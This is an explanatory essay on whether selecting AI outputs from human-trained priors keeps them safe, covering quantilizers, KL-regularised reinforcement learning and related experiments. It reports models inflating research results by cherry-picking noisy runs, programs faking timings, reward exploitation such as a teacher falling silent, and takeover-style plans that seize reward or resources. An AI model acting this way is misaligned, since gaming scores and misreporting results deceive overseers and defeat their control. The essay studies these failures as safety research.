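*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti et al., 2025) measured how often judges rated AI agents' work on real freelance projects at least as good as the work a paid professional had delivered. The best agent scored 2.5% in October 2025. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 at high effort and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

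Fable 5.2 scored 41.3%, but a professional as good as the original one would also score below 100%. If a second professional of the same standard redid every project, and judges never called a tie, the new work would be rated at least as good about half the time. If judges called a quarter of the pairs equal, the figure would be about 63%. Fable 5.2 is therefore still below a single professional making one attempt per project, but much closer than a comparison with 100% would imply.

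An average like this can also hide projects on which the agent fails badly, and those failures matter a great deal to an employer. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that the research group Epoch AI tried those two models and four others on tasks from its own work, and none met the standard the group sets for employees.

### Rediscovering a training method

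Another Epoch AI test used a single published invention as its human baseline. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes how the group asked two models to invent a new way of training language models. It compared their results with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, a recent human method in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. Neither model had seen this method, and each could use 3,000 hours of computing on graphics chips. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35% of the human method's gain, or 15% after adjusting for how much its method slowed training, and seems to have done so by copying older techniques. Claude Fable 5's method brought no improvement.

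Both models reported better results than these, but they had repeated almost identical training runs and kept the ones that scored best. Fable 5 described the repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". This is best-of-n selection, but the differences in score between these runs were mostly noise.

The baseline was also harder to beat than it may seem. Epoch AI chose a method that had worked, and other researchers had presumably tried many that hadn't. If 50 teams had each made a similar effort and only one had found a method this good, it would be fair to compare that method with the best of 50 runs by the model. Opus 5.5 beat Sherburn's experts in the same month, but the two results don't contradict each other. Opus 5.5 is a newer model, it was given a defined research problem and a separate agent to write the code, and it had to beat the best of a few attempts instead of an invention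 picked from a whole field.

### Games, code and mathematics compared

The systems in the earlier sections faced equally varied opponents. *An apple picking model for AI R&D* reports that the system in the GPU programming contest beat the best human programs by more than 15%. The expert engineers who set the task accepted the result as legitimate and thought the winning strategy was similar to the best human ones but better executed.

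| Case | Human baseline | Result | Training beyond human data |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChessFormer 1000 | Best players in its data | Ahead by about 450 rating points | None |
| Allie with adaptive search | The 2500-rated players it imitated | Level | None |
| AlphaGo | Lee Sedol, a top professional | Won 4–1 | Self-play |
| AlphaCode | Average contestant | Slightly below | Almost none |
| Shypula and colleagues' best model | Fastest human program for each problem | Ahead by 0.8% | Machine-written programs |
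| Yuksekgonul and colleagues' GPU programs | Best contest entry | Ahead by over 15% | Training on its own best programs |
| Nvidia model at the informatics Olympiad | Best contestant | 535.4 points to 498.27 | Reinforcement learning, another AI's solutions |
| FunSearch | Largest known cap set for eight digits | 512 to 496 | Probably little |
| OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof | All published mathematics | New theorem | Extensive |

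Of the four systems that learned almost entirely from people, only FunSearch beat a human record. It needed millions of samples and an exact scorer to do so. Nobody knows how many hours mathematicians had spent on the earlier record of 496.

The Nvidia model came closest to competing on equal terms. It kept to the contestants' limits on time and submissions, but it wrote far more programs per problem than any contestant could. Nobody has tried to match human and AI budgets for the theorems of 2026. OpenAI's work on Navier–Stokes would have cost about $6.5 million at public prices, enough to pay 32 mathematicians $200,000 each for a year. Nobody hired such a team to look for the same kind of flow, and a fair comparison is no longer possible because the proof is public.

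## Does drawing from a human prior still make strong outputs safe?

When a selected output is better than anything people have produced, they have little experience to judge whether it is safe. One response, the anchoring argument, is that people rarely do anything catastrophic, so a model that imitates them should rarely suggest anything catastrophic, and selection can only return what the model has suggested.

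Beren Millidge makes a version of this argument in the forum post *Deconfusing direct vs amortised optimization*. A direct optimizer, such as a tree search, works out the best answer to each problem as it comes up. An amortised optimizer applies a general rule it learned from many solved examples, as a language model does when it predicts a token. With enough computing power, a direct optimizer can act in ways unlike anything it did before, whereas an amortised one should stay near its examples. If most of those examples show safe behaviour, more computing power should even make an amortised optimizer safer, because it will match them more closely.

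This kind of safety limits what a model can produce. Some people have proposed asking a future model for a textbook from the year 2100 that explains how to make AI safe. Millidge objects that the training data contains no such book, so a perfect predictor would write what people today imagine the book might say.

Anthropic's *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) presents a more recent view related to the anchoring view. It describes a language model as having learned to simulate many characters, one of which later training brings out as the assistant, and recommends reasoning about the assistant's psychology partly as one would about a person's. This concerns how the assistant usually behaves, which may be a poor guide to the one output in a million that a search selects.

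Commenters on Millidge's post noted that people can build direct optimizers on top of amortized ones. Best-of-n is a simple example, and AlphaGo did it with tree search. Millidge also expects advanced AI to combine the two, so anyone making the anchoring argument has to explain how much safety remains once selection begins.

### A guarantee for limited selection

Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), gave a precise answer in a paper presented in 2016. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarises the proposal, called a quantilizer. A quantilizer starts with a base distribution over actions, such as how likely a person is to take each one. It ranks the actions by a judge's score, then picks at random from the top fraction $q$ of the distribution. At $q = 1$ it imitates people, and as $q$ approaches zero it becomes an ordinary maximiser.

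For the haulage firm's five routes, the top tenth of the distribution consists of route E, which has a probability of 0.01, and 0.09 of route A's probability of 0.40. A quantilizer with $q = 0.1$ therefore picks E 10% of the time and A 90% of the time, for an average score of 73.

The quantilizer's safety guarantee follows from the way it rescales probabilities. It discards everything outside the top fraction and divides what is left by $q$, so that the probabilities again add up to one. If $D(a)$ is the base probability of action $a$ and $Q(a)$ its new probability, then

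$$Q(a) \le \frac{D(a)}{q}$$

Now let $c(a)$ be any harm from the action that the judge overlooks, with zero meaning none. Multiplying both sides by $c(a)$ and adding up over all actions gives

$$\sum_a Q(a)\,c(a) \;\le\; \frac{1}{q}\sum_a D(a)\,c(a)$$

The quantilizer's expected harm is at most $1/q$ times the base distribution's. If the dispatchers' routes cause an average of £5 of unnoticed damage per trip, the quantilizer with $q = 0.1$ causes an average of at most £50 per trip. The average reaches £50 if route E causes all the damage, at £500 per use, and falls to zero if route B causes it all, because the quantilizer never chooses B.

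This protection doesn't require anyone to know what the harm is or which actions cause it. According to MIRI, no other strategy with the same protection achieves a better expected score. Best-of-n gives a similar guarantee. It can return an action only if that action appears in at least one of the $n$ draws, so no action becomes more than $n$ times as likely as it was in a single draw. A comment in *Explained simply quantilizers* describes best-of-n as simpler and almost as good.

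### When the guarantee is weak

Repeated selection can do far more harm than the guarantee for a single choice suggests. Suppose a weak bridge will collapse if lorries cross it ten days in a row, and dispatchers use it on one day in ten, at random. Their chance of destroying it in any given ten days is one in ten billion. If the plans that use the bridge are the top 10%, a quantilizer with $q = 0.1$ sends lorries over it every day. If each day's crossings did separate damage, the expected total would rise at most tenfold, but the collapse depends on ten consecutive days of crossings, so it becomes ten billion times as likely. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends the method to repeated decisions, but assumes that the costs are independent. The dispatchers could also quantilize whole ten-day plans, which again limits the increase in expected harm to tenfold but makes good plans much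 harder to find by sampling.

The guarantee also offers little protection if the base distribution is already dangerous. Ordinary decisions in a hospital or an army can do great harm as well as great good. The average person's decisions may do more good than harm, but a quantilizer might multiply only the harm.

*How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) finds that quantilization offers the best guaranteed performance when the judge may badly overrate an action but can underrate one only by a limited amount. If the judge may underrate actions without limit, either plain imitation or full optimisation offers a better guarantee.

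Carey also tested quantilizers on three simple simulated tasks, each with a flawed score. In a pinball game, for example, a program can score indefinitely by trapping the ball between two bumpers, which the designer did not want. On all three tasks, quantilizers trained on the better human demonstrations outperformed programs trained to maximise the flawed score. But a quantilizer clearly outperformed plain imitation on only one task, controlling a hopping robot, and it needed the top 1% of demonstrations to do so. Quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation on the other two, including pinball, which was the only task to which the guarantee applied.

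### One useful answer in a million

A quantilizer with $q = 0.1$ is of little use if its prior rarely produces useful answers. If useful superhuman answers have a total probability of $p$ under the prior, finding one takes about $1/p$ draws, and the limit on expected harm rises to about $1/p$ times the expected harm of a single draw.

Suppose $p$ is one in a million and a perfect judge accepts only useful answers. Let $h$ be the share of the model's outputs that are catastrophic in some way the judge overlooks. By Bayes' rule, the chance that an accepted answer is catastrophic is

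$$h \times \frac{\Pr(\text{useful} \mid \text{catastrophic})}{p}$$

The fraction is the rate at which catastrophic outputs pass the judge, divided by the rate at which all outputs pass. It equals one if an output's usefulness is unrelated to whether it is catastrophic. In the worst case, either every catastrophic output passes or every output that passes is catastrophic.

| Share of all outputs that are catastrophic | Share of accepted answers, if unrelated | If catastrophic outputs pass 1,000 times as often | Worst case |
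|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10 | All |
| 1 in a million | 1 in a million | 1 in 1,000 | All |
| 1 in a billion | 1 in a billion | 1 in a million | 1 in 1,000 |
| 1 in a trillion | 1 in a trillion | 1 in a billion | 1 in a million |

The guarantee is for the worst case, so it is useless in the first two rows. To rely on the third row, the user has to know that the model produces a catastrophic output at most once in a billion samples. Showing that with 95% confidence would take about three billion samples, all of them harmless, and a reviewer who could recognise harm in any of them.

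Weaker selection doesn't avoid the problem. For any $q$ above $p$, a quantilizer returns a useful answer with probability $p/q$ and a catastrophic one with probability at most $h/q$. The worst-case ratio of useful to catastrophic answers is therefore $p/h$, however hard the user selects. If useful answers are a thousand times as common as catastrophic ones in the prior, the ratio is a thousand to one, but if both are equally rare, a catastrophic answer can be as likely as a useful one. The trade-off between usefulness and safety thus depends on how $h$ compares with $p$, and $p$ is smaller for more ambitious tasks.

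The human record may also understate $h$. Human actions rarely cause catastrophes, partly because few people could cause one even if they tried. Searching for exceptionally effective outputs weakens that protection, even if the model's apparent motives are no worse than those of the people it imitates.

### Plans sampled for success

Rob Bensinger argues more strongly against anchoring in MIRI's *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* (2023). He imagines drawing plans at random from every plan that anyone could write down, with shorter ones more likely, and keeping one that would succeed at a superhumanly ambitious task, such as inventing a way to run a copy of a human brain on a computer at high speed. He argues that carrying out such a plan would very probably kill everyone.

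On this view, the danger comes from the task, whoever or whatever wrote the plan, and nothing in the plan has to be hostile. Solving such a hard problem requires gaining knowledge and abilities that would also make other dangerous things possible. Plans that achieve very difficult things also tend to involve gathering resources and removing threats, because this makes success more likely, and people both use resources and pose threats.

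Drawing from a human-trained prior is very different from drawing at random from all possible plans, because the prior favours the sort of plans people write. Bensinger expects this difference to matter less as systems become more capable. A system can model people without resembling them, just as a weather model does not resemble a cloud. A network that imitates people well enough to invent new technology might therefore do so through a process very unlike human thought. A commenter on *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* objects that talk of random sampling leaves out an important tendency of neural network training to favour simple solutions among those that fit the data.

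Much of this disagreement concerns how quickly humanlike plans stop working as tasks get harder. Suppose one in a million of a model's plans is alien and the rest are humanlike. If 10% of humanlike plans and 50% of alien ones succeed on an easy task, only about five in a million successful plans are alien. If one humanlike plan in a billion and one alien plan in a hundred succeed on a very hard task, about 91% of successful plans are alien, even though the prior is the same.

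These numbers are invented, and nobody has measured the real ones. If humanlike plans keep succeeding reasonably often on hard tasks, the prior will still dominate the results. The unit distance disproof fits that possibility, since number theorists already knew its ingredients. But a proof doesn't need to gather resources or overcome opposition, so it is weak evidence about plans that do.

### Does a better answer have to be a stranger one?

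Many improvements need far less selection than one in a million. A vote among the routing model's answers picks route A, which already has a probability of 0.40. Always choosing A makes it 2.5 times as likely, so the expected harm rises by at most that factor. Much of the evidence that imitators can beat the people they learned from, including the ChessFormer result, comes from this kind of denoising. The anchoring argument is convincing in these cases, provided that people's ordinary behaviour is acceptable.

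A long run of individually likely choices can be very unlikely as a whole. If a chess model always plays a move that half its demonstrators would play, a demonstrator would make the same 40 choices in a row about once in a trillion games. This is harmless in chess, but it matters in cases like the bridge, where the pattern of choices causes the harm.

An output can also be rare because it is hard to find, without being alien. Someone guessing the code to a six-digit lock has a one-in-a-million chance of being right, but the correct code is no stranger than the others. A correct thousand-step calculation may be unlikely only because the model could make a mistake at each step. Selecting it greatly raises its probability without making it more dangerous.

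Selection makes harmful outputs more common only if the judge rewards them, directly or by accident. A proof checker checks whether the argument is valid, so selecting proofs with it should keep harm near the level in the table's "unrelated" column. A judge that rewards profit or speed could make harm more common, because cutting corners may raise the score, as it did for the GPU programs that faked their timing.

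Staying close to the human prior does not prevent failure if the judge overrates a bad output that is also close to the prior. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) illustrates this with five possible outputs whose probabilities and true values are known exactly. The base distribution has an average true value of 0.31. With one flawed judge, optimisation raised this to about 0.67, but further optimisation lowered it to 0.40. With another, selection reduced the true value from the start, because the judge overrated a bad output that was already easy to reach. Even a method that could depart only a limited amount from the base distribution ended with a true value of 0.04, while the judge's score was 0.87.

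Selection can also make a player both stronger and more humanlike. Jacob and colleagues found that moderate search did this for the Maia chess models. Search improved the models' predictions of people's moves, and the improvement was larger for people rated above the players whose games the model had learned from. Search therefore seems to change a weak player's choices in some of the same ways that practice does. But a stronger search produced AlphaGo's move 37, which almost no one would have played.

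These replies show that harm need not increase as fast as the guarantee allows. But they rely on facts about the task and the judge, so any safety they establish doesn't come from the human prior alone.

### Close to the model, far from people

The guarantee is also limited because it compares the selected outputs with the model's distribution, which only approximates what people would do. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) argue in *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* that this difference could be decisive for very capable systems.

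Their subject is reinforcement learning with a KL penalty or limit, which is closely related to quantilization. A quantilizer that picks from the top millionth of a distribution has a KL divergence of $\ln(1{,}000{,}000)$, or 13.8 nats, from it. (A nat is the unit that goes with natural logarithms, equal to about 1.44 bits.)

KL divergence depends on the order of the two distributions. Training a model to predict people heavily penalises it for giving almost no probability to something they do, but hardly penalises it for giving a little probability to something they never do. If a model puts one millionth of its probability on behaviour no person would show, its loss rises by only about a millionth of a nat per prediction. A limit on the trained system's divergence from the model then allows the system to adopt that behaviour, even though its divergence from real people would be infinite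 because they never act that way.

Cohen and colleagues consider an ideal Bayesian imitator to see how large this gap might become. It starts with every computer program that might describe how people act, weighting shorter programs more heavily, and then gives more weight to those that predicted the observed behaviour well.

Suppose such an imitator has watched the haulage firm's dispatchers for years, and one day the depot floods for the first time. One program predicts that the dispatchers will carry on planning sensibly. Another predicts that they will plan sensibly until the depot floods and then do something bizarre. Both have predicted every past decision equally well, so the second program is less probable only because it is longer. If it is 20 bits longer, its weight is about one millionth of the first program's.

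A trained system that adopts the bizarre behaviour incurs a one-time penalty of about 20 bits, or 14 nats, because the imitator gave that behaviour such a small probability. After that, the imitator assigns most of its probability to the second program and predicts that the behaviour will continue, so continuing adds almost no further penalty.

### What the theorem requires

The main theorem generalises this example. Let $\xi$ be the Bayesian imitator, $U$ the system's goal, and $E$ an event that has never happened before and has just occurred. For any target value $v$ below the best achievable, there is a policy $\pi$ that does better than $v$ and whose total divergence from the imitator, in bits, is roughly at most

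$$d + K(U) + K(E) + K(v\,\xi)$$

$K$ is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes something, and $d$ is a constant that the paper describes as small. The last term is the hardest to interpret. It depends on the target value multiplied by the probability that the imitator gave to everything that has happened so far, and the limit is tight only if that product has a short description.

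The limit doesn't depend on how safe the demonstrators were or how long the system will keep running. More training data affects it indirectly, by leaving fewer simple events unprecedented, which increases $K(E)$. But Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event yet to occur grows extremely slowly. Even a person with decades of experience still meets simple situations for the first time.

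The theorem shows only that a policy with a nearly perfect score can be close to the imitator. It becomes a warning if the score leaves out something important and nearly perfect scores require behaviour that people would not want. The system must also be clever enough to find such a policy. The paper's main example is a system that gets the highest possible reward by taking control of the process that sets the reward.

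A different measure of distance would not necessarily help. Cohen and colleagues also consider limiting the total variation distance, which measures how much probability moves from some outcomes to others. Under that limit, even if the base model copies the demonstrators perfectly, only the actions that are best for the flawed score become more likely. A KL limit at least rules out actions to which the base model gives a probability of exactly zero, but a language model never gives any action zero probability.

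Real networks may be less uncertain in unfamiliar situations than the ideal imitator. Rudner, Lu and colleagues (2022), in *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations*, trained networks to copy expert control of simulated robots, including a hand that opens a door. The networks' predictions became more confident in situations unlike the demonstrations, when they should have become less so. A base model with this flaw would leave the system little room for bizarre behaviour, but would hold it to confident guesses that may be wrong. In these experiments, keeping the system close to bad guesses made learning slow and unstable. The networks were much smaller than language models and learned from far fewer examples, so it is unclear whether room for bizarre behaviour or confident wrong guesses would be the worse problem in a large model.

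### The silent teacher

Cohen and colleagues tested the idea on the base version of Mixtral, an open language model from Mistral. Mixtral wrote a student's side of a conversation, and a system trained with reinforcement learning wrote the teacher's side. The system was rewarded when a separate program, scoring from zero to one, rated the student's replies as positive in tone. Each conversation ended at 256 tokens.

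The researchers built the system so that it could not exceed a KL budget of either 10 or 20 nats over the whole conversation. By the best-of-n formula, these budgets correspond to picking the best of about 60,000 and 1.3 billion samples. They ran three experiments with the larger budget and four with the smaller, and discarded one of the four because the system had learned too little.

With a budget of 20 nats, the teacher learned to say nothing. An empty reply from the student counted as neutral and earned a reward of 0.5, so a long series of blank turns steadily accumulated reward. The first few silences used much of the budget, but they made further silences more probable under Mixtral, so each later one used very little. The teacher also switched from double to single spacing, which fitted more turns into the conversation. A budget of 10 nats allowed only part of this strategy, but the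 teacher still moved towards silence.

GPT-3.5 Turbo, an older OpenAI model, compared pairs of conversations and preferred the original Mixtral teacher to the 10-nat version 84.7% of the time and to the 20-nat version 88.7% of the time. It also rated the original more complex or unpredictable than the 20-nat version in 96.0% of comparisons.

When the researchers lengthened the conversations but kept the total divergence budget the same, empty replies remained about as common with a budget of 10 nats and became more common with 20, even though the average divergence per token was lower. A system can therefore change its behaviour completely while its average divergence stays small, if the divergence needed for that change occurs near the beginning.

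Cohen and colleagues argue that real teachers fall silent like this in fewer than one conversation in 22,000, the rate that corresponds to 10 nats. If so, the system stayed closer to Mixtral than to the people whose writing Mixtral learned from. But their estimate is a guess about the training data. Web text includes blank worksheets and damaged transcripts, which might make a series of empty turns less rare than it seems.

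The experiment confirms one step of the argument, that a system can push a predictive model into simple, unhelpful behaviour and keep it there with only a small penalty. It leaves most of the theorem untested. The conversation began normally, so it did not involve an unprecedented event. The theorem relies on near-perfect strategies being simple because a short program can search for them, but silence is simple for reasons unrelated to its score. The outcome, a rude teacher, was also far from catastrophic. The researchers say that both Mixtral and the training were too weak to validate the theory directly.

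### Don't do anything I might never do

The paper's remedy is to make the imitator pessimistic. It keeps every program that remains reasonably plausible and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns. If two programs are left after the flood, for example, it uses the lower of their two probabilities for each action.

| Action | Program 1 | Program 2 | Pessimistic imitator |
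|---|---|---|---|
| Divert lorries to another depot | 70% | 50% | 50% |
| Wait for the water to fall | 30% | 40% | 30% |
| Drive through the flood | 0% | 10% | 0% |

The last column adds up to 80%, and the imitator asks a person for help the other 20% of the time. If one of the plausible programs describes the dispatchers correctly, the imitator never gives an action a higher probability than they would. Any system within a given KL limit of the imitator is then within the same limit of the dispatchers, so it will never drive through a flood if they never would.

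Cohen and colleagues acknowledge several drawbacks. Nobody knows how to build such an imitator efficiently, so they could not test it. The system sometimes has to stop and ask, though an earlier proof shows that it does so less and less often. Avoiding actions people would never take may also limit what a superhuman system can achieve. They describe their goal as "non-catastrophic, decently-superhuman performance" and say they have no route to the very best performance.

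This restriction would probably still allow Move 37, since a few strong players might have chosen it. The pessimistic imitator protects people by excluding any method that no person would ever have tried, whether it is a brilliant new proof or a disaster.

### Pessimistic judges and better measures of likeness

Later researchers have tried versions of pessimism that are easier to build, mostly by changing the judge. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) trained a reward model to avoid overrating unfamiliar answers. A KL penalty made the language model much better when it was trained with an ordinary reward model, but with the pessimistic one it did better without the penalty. This suggests that the penalty had mainly been compensating for the judge's mistakes, and that staying close to the prior can matter less when the judge is more pessimistic.

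*From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) applies the same idea to best-of-n. The method subtracts a penalty from the score of any answer that looks unlike the model's typical ones, on the grounds that the judge is reliable only for typical answers. The paper tests this on mathematics and reasoning problems. The method has the same drawback as the pessimistic imitator, because a correct but unusual answer also loses points. For example, route E might score below route A if its penalty were more than 30 points.

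*Right in the Right Way* (2026) tested whether a KL penalty keeps outputs humanlike in practice. It first trained models on human examples, then used reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards and a KL penalty. On a number puzzle called Countdown, the models exploited flaws in the reward more than 96% of the time, whatever the strength of the penalty. In story writing, even the strongest penalty produced less humanlike results than the study's own method, VARL. VARL, which uses a discriminator (a network that learns to tell the model's outputs from people's), reduced the exploitation on Countdown to 1%.

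According to the study, this happens because a KL penalty works token by token, while the qualities people care about belong to the whole output. A text can consist of likely tokens and still be something no person would write. The discriminator's success suggests that training can preserve human likeness better by measuring it more directly. But the discriminator is also learned, so a system that searches hard enough may find outputs that the discriminator wrongly classifies as humanlike.
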